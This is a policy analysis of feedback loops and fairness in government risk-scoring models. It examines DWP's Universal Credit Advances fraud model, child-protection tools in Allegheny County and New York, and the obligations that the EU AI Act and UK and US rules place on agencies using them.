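Small agencies will struggle to measure this. In a random sample of 750 cases with 15 violations, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.15, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because both versions score the same cases. Staff can more easily check a sample of the cases flagged only by the version that uses history. If they find no more violations there than in the control group, the agency should drop the history inputs. If the two versions flag nearly the same people, a loop may still exist, because other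 inputs may carry the same information.

### Appeals and reversals

If officials are harsher on flagged requests, they will probably wrongly refuse more of them than of the requests in the control group. Appeals can reveal this, but the agency has to measure successful appeals as a share of all refusals rather than as a share of appeals. For example, if 100 refusals of flagged requests lead to ten appeals, six might succeed, while 100 refusals in the control group might lead to four appeals, of which three succeed. The success rate of appeals is then lower for flagged requests (60% compared with 75%), but those appeals reveal twice as many wrong refusals.

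The difference could also arise because people in one group had more money at stake or better advice. Many people never appeal, so a low number of reversals is weak evidence that the decisions were right. A more reliable test is to have a second official re-decide a random sample of refusals from both groups without seeing the first decision.

According to DWP's record for the model that checks Universal Credit advances, claimants can appeal payment decisions in the usual way, with no separate process for the model. A refused claimant can ask again instead of appealing, so counting appeals would miss many mistakes. The department could also count how many people it refused an advance went on to receive Universal Credit normally. Some of them might have misstated something in the first request, but a high number would suggest that officials had refused many honest people. When an agency finds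 a wrong refusal by any of these methods, it needs to correct the file before it retrains the model.

### Hospital injuries among children in Allegheny County

The first four tests use the agency's own records, so they can miss a mistake that all its staff share. Comparing scores with harms recorded by someone outside the agency avoids this problem. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*. They calculated scores for children reported before the county began using the tool, then linked the children to hospital records.

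Children with the highest scores had hospital visits for injury at about three times the rate of children with low scores. They also had more visits for self-harm and for injuries that doctors attributed to abuse. The researchers used cancer as a check, because maltreatment should not affect it, and found no similar difference. This makes it less likely that high-scoring children simply appeared in the hospital's records more often. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that some families take a child to hospital for a minor injury more readily than others, because nearly every child with cancer gets hospital treatment.

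This is the best evidence that the tool predicts more than the county's own decisions. Its developers trained it on removals from home, yet its scores also distinguish children by a harm that caseworkers do not record. The referrals predate the tool's launch, so the scores could not have affected the county's decisions or the injuries. But an injury does not prove maltreatment. Poor housing and dangerous streets also injure children, and families with long records of public services may be more exposed to them.

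The study cannot show whether investigating a family makes a child safer. The county had already investigated many of these families and removed some of the children. If 12 of every 100 high-scoring children were later injured, the county's work might have prevented another 12 injuries or none, and the study could not distinguish between the two. Measuring the effect requires comparing similar children whom the agency treated differently, as in the Colorado trial, where only some hotline teams could see the score.

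A study of old referrals also cannot rule out a loop that began after the launch, but the county could repeat the study for each later version of the model. If the scores began to predict removals better and injuries worse, the model might be learning the habits of staff. Successful help for high-scoring families would also weaken the link between scores and injuries, so the county would need a control group to tell a failing model from a useful one.

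### The Advances model's fairness assessment

In July 2025, DWP published a partial audit of this kind for its Advances model, a fairness assessment covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged requests from different groups, and how often officials then refused the flagged requests. The assessment counts every refusal as a correct referral. In the table, a figure of 2 means twice the rate in the comparison group.

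| Group | Comparison group | Rate of flagging | Refusal rate among flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
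| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP regards the result as good when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. By this standard, the model did badly for non-UK nationals and for everyone aged 45 or over. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, but decided to retrain it. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others.

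The figures do show some over-referral. Dividing 1 by the last column gives the number of requests the model flagged for each refusal, relative to the comparison group. It flagged 1.7 times as many for people aged 55 to 65 and more than four times as many for people aged 66 and over, although the oldest group made only 0.1% of requests. If officials' decisions were right, the model flagged older people's requests on weaker grounds than those of people aged 35 to 44.

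The evidence for over-referral of non-UK nationals is weaker, because officials refused flagged requests from non-UK and UK nationals at about the same rate. If those refusals were right, flagged requests from the two groups were about equally likely to be fraudulent. Honest non-UK nationals still bore a heavier burden, because out of every thousand requests from each group, more than twice as many of theirs were flagged and later approved.

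DWP's standard also misses a problem. The model flagged couples nearly as often as single claimants, but officials refused couples' flagged requests only a quarter as often. Couples therefore had over four times as many flags per refusal, yet the assessment calls the result good because both ratios of couples to single claimants are below 1.

### Why refusals cannot settle the matter

When both figures for a group are above 1, DWP considers the result good, but a feedback loop could produce the same figures. The model flagged claimants aged 16 to 24 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and officials refused more of the younger group's flagged requests. Young claimants may make more fraudulent requests, or officials may be quicker to disbelieve them. In the second case, a model trained on the refusals will learn to flag more young people, and DWP will again consider the result good at its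 next assessment. DWP hides the model's rating from these officials, but they may still be able to see a claimant's age.

Officials' mistakes can also hide over-referral. Suppose the model flags 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 1,000 from non-UK nationals. Of the UK nationals' requests, 100 are fraudulent, and officials refuse exactly those. Of the non-UK nationals' requests, only 50 are fraudulent, but officials refuse those and 47 honest ones because the foreign documents look unfamiliar. That makes 97 refusals against 100, which gives the published ratio of 0.97 even though the model's flags are correct half as often for non-UK nationals. The same ratio could also arise if officials missed more fraud among non-UK nationals. DWP could find out which is closer to the truth by having other officials decide a sample again with nationality hidden, where the rules allow it.

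Average refusal rates can mislead even when every refusal is correct. Suppose the model flags any request with at least a 10% chance of fraud. Among flagged requests, a group with a few very risky ones will have a higher refusal rate than a group whose requests are all just above 10%, although the threshold is the same for both. A fairer comparison would use requests with similar scores, especially near the threshold.

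A single year's figures also cannot show whether the disparities are growing. DWP had not published such detailed results before, so outsiders could not compare them with results for an earlier version of the system.

### What the threefold advantage is worth

The assessment's best evidence for the model is that officials refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the control group. DWP says it made that group by combining random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the group was high-risk and DWP did not reweight the results, the ratio could not exceed 2, because even if officials refused none of the low-risk half, the group's refusal rate would be half that of the flagged requests. DWP must therefore have sampled the same fraction of each kind or adjusted the results afterwards, and it could easily publish which it did.

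DWP does not publish the refusal rates behind the ratio, but its other figures put loose limits on them. Since the model cannot have flagged more than 100% of requests from people aged 66 and over, the ratio of 49.24 means it flagged at most 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44. In every other group under 66, the limit is 5.7% or lower. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties campaign group Big Brother Watch, says the model scores almost a million requests a year, so it would flag no more than about 58,000 of them.

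In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the department's most senior official said that officials had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years. That is roughly 2,300 a year, or at least 4% of those flagged. The upper limit is about 22%, which is the share they would refuse if they refused 7.5% of the control group. Fraud and error account for at most 7.5% of the money paid in advances (£60 million of £0.8 billion). On either figure, officials approved most flagged requests.

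According to the same letter, the model directly saved less than £5.0 million over the three years. The National Audit Office estimated £4.4 million since May 2022. The higher figure is about £710 for each of the 7,000 refusals. Claimants repay advances out of later benefits, so refusing an honest person saves the department little or nothing. The savings estimate is therefore sound only if nearly all the refusals were correct.

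Advances fraud has fallen much further than the model alone can explain. In his letter, Schofield wrote that before the department tightened its controls, it received about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £100–150 million. At the hearing, he credited much of the fall to identity checks and conventional data matching. He also wrote that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests were fraudulent. But it already sends randomly selected requests to officials, so it has most of what such a programme would need.

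### The department's defence and its critics

Couling told the Public Accounts Committee that the assessment had been misunderstood. Fraudsters often pretend to belong to groups entitled to more money, such as disabled people, so a model that finds fraud will also appear to target those groups. In Couling's view, the right question is whether the model is better at finding fraudsters than at "snaring legitimate claimants". The department has therefore renamed the fairness assessment an effectiveness assessment.

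Unequal rates of flagging are poor evidence of bias on their own. But the disability example does not match the assessment, in which the model flagged people who reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as others. Couling's question is a good one, but answering it requires knowing how many honest people the model flagged, which DWP has not published.

Couling also said that eligibility rules explain the over-referrals. Pensioners cannot normally claim Universal Credit unless they have a younger partner, and many people from abroad cannot claim it either, so the model also flags people in both groups who are entitled to it. The pension rule could explain the over-referral of people aged 66 and over, but it is less convincing for those aged 45 to 54, whom the model also over-referred. Couling suggested that some of them have pensioner partners, but across all ages the model flagged couples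 less often than single people.

The department has a stronger case when it compares the model with the alternatives. Before it had the model and its other data checks, it required claimants to attend an appointment in person to get an advance, which must have inconvenienced a far larger number of honest people. Wrong referrals also cost the department money, so it has a reason to reduce them. Schofield described machine learning as a small part of the department's work that it was still testing.

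Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that DWP would not say whether the model had saved more than it cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questioned whether the tool was proportionate given its small savings. Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, because it lacks data on race and gender. The National Audit Office noted that the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims, but also encouraged DWP to keep developing its use of data.

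The critics are right that data is missing. In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, and the answer published by UK Parliament contained none. Big Brother Watch wants the department to stop using any model with unexplained bias. That rule would be sensible for large disparities that persist after the agency has investigated them, but applying it to every difference would also stop the use of tools that are better than the checks they replaced.

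A model that leaves out nationality can still flag some nationalities more often than others. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) closed an inquiry by the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain. After seeing classified information, the IMA was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards were effective. That rules out the most direct kind of discrimination, but the model still flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, presumably because other inputs differ between the groups.

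The retraining was under way by December 2025. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the Public Accounts Committee on 3 September, concerns the model's effectiveness assessment. To judge the retraining, MPs need the same two figures for each group as in 2025, along with the refusal rates behind them and a new comparison with the control group. A fall in flags per refusal for older claimants would be good news, but a rise in refusals among flagged non-UK nationals could result from either better selection or harsher officials.

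### When to retrain, redesign or withdraw

If the agency has reliable outcome data, retraining is the right response when a model fits some group badly or people's behaviour has changed. Retraining will not repair a model if the outcomes recorded in its training data are wrong. DWP should therefore include the random cases in its training data, with the correct weights, and have a second official check a sample of the refusals.

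An agency should redesign any part of the system that the tests identify as a problem. If people flagged only because of their history have no more violations than the control group, the agency should remove history from the model's inputs. If staff often wrongly refuse flagged cases, the agency has reason to change how they handle referrals. If scores do not predict any harm recorded outside the agency, the model needs a different outcome to predict.

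It is easier to decide on withdrawal if the agency sets a minimum benefit before launch. It might require at least three more violations per 100 checks than random selection finds. Suppose it finds violations in 6% of 2,000 flagged cases and 2% of 750 random ones. The difference is four percentage points, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/2,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/750) ≈ 1.4 points.

The true advantage is probably between 2.6 and 5.4 points, so the agency should collect more random cases before deciding. If the whole range later falls below three points, it should withdraw the model. It should also withdraw any model whose expense and burden on honest people outweigh its savings, or any model it cannot test.

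On the published evidence, the Advances model probably finds fraud better than random selection does, and nobody has shown that it is in a feedback loop. This evidence justifies retraining the model but doesn't show that it is worth its cost. DWP should publish the running cost and the refusal rates, and set a date by which it will stop using the model if older claimants are still being over-referred.

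A deadline matters because an agency can always try another adjustment. Amsterdam had already reweighted its welfare model once. When the live pilot missed the goals the city had set at the start, the city shelved the model instead of adjusting it again.

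## What the law requires and what people can contest

Amsterdam chose to test its model, but agencies are mostly not required to look for feedback loops. The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers these loops, but its requirements for them do not apply until December 2027. British and American rules already apply but are less specific.

### The EU rule on systems that keep learning

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits and systems that help police assess whether a person will offend. It does not include systems that rank restaurants for inspection. Under Article 6, a listed system can be exempt if it does only preparatory work, but not if it profiles people. A benefit office therefore could not use this exemption for a system that profiles claimants to choose which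 claims staff read.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that keep learning once they are in use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain.

It is unclear whether this rule applies to an agency that retrains its model only occasionally. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the rule as covering only online learning, in which a model keeps updating itself as new data arrive. On that reading, the rule does not cover a model that staff retrain twice a year on a fixed set of files. A court could read the rule more broadly, because a model retrained in June on cases it selected in March has also learned after its release and creates the same feedback loop. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but an agency would be unwise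 to rely on it.

The same paper argues that loops in models that do not update themselves may still breach Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. This argument holds if the loop makes the model less accurate. In enforcement, however, a loop can raise the measured accuracy, which the agency could then present as proof of compliance. Article 15(1) therefore helps only if the agency measures accuracy on outcomes that the score cannot influence.

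### Data, oversight and impact assessment

Article 10 fills most of the gap, because it applies to the training and test data of high-risk systems whether or not they keep learning. Developers must examine the data, and act on what they find, for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". When an agency retrains a model on its own case files, those files become training data, so on a plain reading the agency must examine them each time.

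Article 10 also requires developers to consider their assumptions about what the data measure. If DWP were subject to the Act, it would have to address whether a refused advance is a good measure of fraud. Developers must also identify gaps in the data, such as a group of businesses that nobody has inspected.

Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, objects that the Act never defines "bias" and that Article 10 is designed mainly to prevent bias before release. The second objection matters more for loops, because a first model trained on files from before its launch, as New York's severe-harm model was, could pass the Article 10 examination and start a loop afterwards. Retraining would require a new examination, but an agency that never retrained its model would not face one, even if it judged the model on files the model had caused it to open. The Act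 separately requires monitoring after release, but according to its recitals this should not cover police forces' sensitive operational data, which may include the patrol records an auditor would need.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, notice when it goes wrong and override it. Deman cites research that people generally do this badly, because they rely too much on the system, tire of its alerts or add their own biases. Oversight is also hard to combine with blinding, since an official who does not know that a score exists cannot override it. But a separate team, rather than the official who decides the case, could see the scores, the control group and the outcomes, and have the power to stop the model. That team could also find a loop more easily, because loops show up only when someone compares many cases.

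Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who will be affected, how the system could harm them, and what the agency will do if it does. The article does not mention feedback loops, so a careless agency could complete the assessment without considering them.

### When the EU duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

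| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting a person's offending from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to test for bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties on data, accuracy, oversight and impact assessment, for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |

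The permission to use sensitive data would help an agency that cannot compare error rates by ethnicity or health because it is not allowed to process that data. The permission applies only where other data would not be enough, and the amendment states that it does not oblige anyone to make the comparison.

The provision in the last row of the table may weaken the rules more than any vague wording does. A system already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties before 2030 only if its design changes significantly. An agency that retrains a model on newer files, with the same inputs and target, could argue that the design has not changed. An office that launches a model in November 2027 might retrain it on the office's own decisions for more than two and a half years before Article 10 applies.

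### The ban on predicting individual offending

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban. It covers police forces and others acting for them. It does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Factors beyond profiling take a system outside the ban only if they are real, substantial and meaningful.

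The guidelines also exclude predictions about places, companies and administrative offences. A benefit office that looks for irregularities will usually be dealing with administrative offences, but it should not rely on national law classifying them that way, because the EU's Court of Justice can still decide that an offence is criminal.

The ban is meant to make authorities judge people on what they have done, not to prevent feedback. It does not cover the kind of patrol prediction in which Ensign and colleagues found runaway loops. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that a system outside the ban will still count as high-risk. That is right for a tool that helps police assess a suspect, but doubtful for a map of likely burglaries, because the policing entries in the high-risk list concern people. A police force that uses only maps may therefore fall outside both the ban and Article 10.

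Regulators have been able to enforce the Act's bans since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, no regulator had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### British and American rules

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This equality duty applies to both old and new systems for as long as an agency uses them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

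The equality duty can therefore require an agency to test its model, and it would cover a loop that directs more and more checks at one ethnic group. The duty would be harder to apply to a loop that affects people with irregular working hours, unless most of them belonged to a protected group. The law also does not prescribe how to test a model. An agency could compare refusal rates by age and nationality, as DWP did, and reasonably argue that it had complied without knowing whether the refusals were correct.

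The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government policy, requires only that departments publish a record of each significant tool. The form that DWP completed for the Advances model has sections on performance, data quality and risks, but no question about feedback loops. The department withheld 17 of the answers, including the model's name and version. Under "risks and mitigations", it repeated its conclusion that concerns about discrimination were minimal.

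In the United States, the main federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for government decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Good monitoring might reveal a feedback loop, but the memorandum does not require a specific test for one. An agency could also argue that a model that only selects cases is not a principal basis for the decisions that follow.

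The memorandum does not bind states, counties or cities, so it does not cover the child-protection models in Allegheny County or New York City. The city requires its agencies to report their automated tools each year, and ACS's entry for the severe-harm model is brief. In a 2023 report, the state comptroller concluded that the city did not have "an effective AI governance framework".

| Rules | Must the agency test for loops? | What must it disclose? |
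|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, in effect, if it trains a high-risk model on data the model has influenced | That it uses the system, and an explanation of some decisions on request |
| UK equality duty | Only as far as needed to check for discrimination | No details of the model |
| UK transparency records | No | Purpose, performance, data and risks, with exemptions |
| US federal memorandum | No, but it must test and monitor in general | A yearly public list of AI uses |
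| New York City reports | No | A yearly entry for each tool |

### Challenging a flag that nobody mentions

New York does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the severe-harm model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that the files her office receives contain no sign that ACS uses such tools. Several lawyers learned of the model from The Markup's reporters.

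Karlena Hamblin grew up in foster care and lost her son to it in 2017. ACS now visits weekly to check on her baby daughter. She believes her history counts against her, but she will probably never learn whether the model flagged her case.

People cannot challenge a flag they do not know about. A parent who knew of one could point out that it rested on malicious calls or on someone else's record. Her lawyer could ask a court whether the criteria were lawful. Secrecy does more damage in a feedback loop, because one wrong entry can keep raising later scores.

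Agencies reply that staff make the decisions and that people can appeal them, as claimants can at DWP. Appeals help someone whom an official wrongly refused, because she can prove she was entitled to the money without knowing why the department checked her. But people who were checked and cleared, who are most of those the Advances model flags, have no decision to appeal. Appeals also cannot correct unequal selection. If a check finds a real violation, the appeal will rightly fail, even if the agency never checks a neighbour with the same violation.

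The EU's right to an explanation has a similar weakness. Under Article 86, a person can ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision taken "on the basis of the output" if the decision significantly affects her. If a score led the agency to investigate her, but the official who then decided her case never saw it, the official can truthfully say that the decision was not based on it. The choice to investigate her was, but she would have to show that the investigation itself affected her significantly. A suspended payment should be enough, but a one-day delay probably would not be.

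Article 86 already applies, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so until then an agency could argue that no system yet qualifies as high-risk. From then on, Article 26 will require agencies to tell people if a listed system helps to make decisions about them, with separate rules for police. An agency might meet that duty by putting a sentence on every claim form, which would not tell people whether the model had flagged them.

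### How far secrecy prevents fraud

DWP withheld its 17 answers under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information whose release could hamper the prevention of crime. This is a strong reason to withhold thresholds, weights and any input that a claimant can change. If an organised group learned that requests naming a new bank account scored highly, it would use old accounts.

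The case for secrecy is much weaker for some of the other answers. A fraudster would probably gain nothing from the model's version number, but a researcher needs it to know whether a disparity grew after retraining. A gang might learn something about its chances from the number of requests the model handles, but it would learn very little from a rounded yearly total. The department could also publish the refusal rates for flagged and random requests without revealing any inputs.

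The argument hardly applies to child protection, because a parent cannot change her age or her history with the agency. In its published replies, ACS instead argues mainly that staff decide every intervention and that its audits compare the model's performance across racial groups. Those audits are useful, but ACS conducts them itself, and The Markup obtained one only through a public records request.

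### Telling the person without telling the official

Blinding means keeping a flag from the official who decides the case, but the agency can still tell the person about it later. DWP could send claimants a notice of the flag after the decision, when it can no longer influence the official. If a claimant then asked the department to reconsider, one official could decide the case again without seeing the notice, while a separate team checked whether the records behind the score were correct. The notice should also stay out of the file that officials would read if the claimant made another request.

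Individual notices could still help organised fraudsters, who could submit 200 requests, each varying one detail, and learn from the notices which details the model reacted to. The department would reveal less by telling everyone selected that "a model or a random draw" had chosen their request. Recipients would not know which it was, but they could still ask the department to correct their records. For benefit fraud, this seems the better compromise.

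Parents in child protection cases need earlier notice, because New York's model affects investigations that are still open, and the evidence from them can reach family court. ACS could tell the parent's lawyer about the score before the first hearing and name the records that raised it most. The lawyer could then decide whether to mention the score in court, where the caseworker and judge would learn of it. This would weaken blinding only slightly, since the specialists who direct the investigators presumably know why they are reviewing the case. A state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, would go further by requiring a civil rights audit before an agency uses such a tool and giving people notice and a right to contest the decision.

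Even a full notice would not let one person discover a feedback loop, because that requires comparing many cases. Outside auditors can make the comparison without the agency publishing its inputs. The IMA's inquiry into the Advances model showed that a watchdog can examine classified material and report a conclusion, although the inquiry did not explain the gap between nationalities.

To look for a loop, auditors would need the score and model version for each case, the chance that the agency would select it, the official's decision and any later reversal. They should repeat the analysis after each retraining and publish the rates, without needing the agency's permission. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality and other rights bodies more limited access. They can obtain documents that the Act requires agencies to keep, through the regulator that supervises AI systems. If an agency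 has never tested for a loop, those documents may contain no test results.

Audits cannot replace notifying people, because auditors are unlikely to find the wrong record in one family's file. Notifying people also costs much less. A small agency that cannot afford a yearly audit could have one every few years, but it would still have little excuse for not notifying people.
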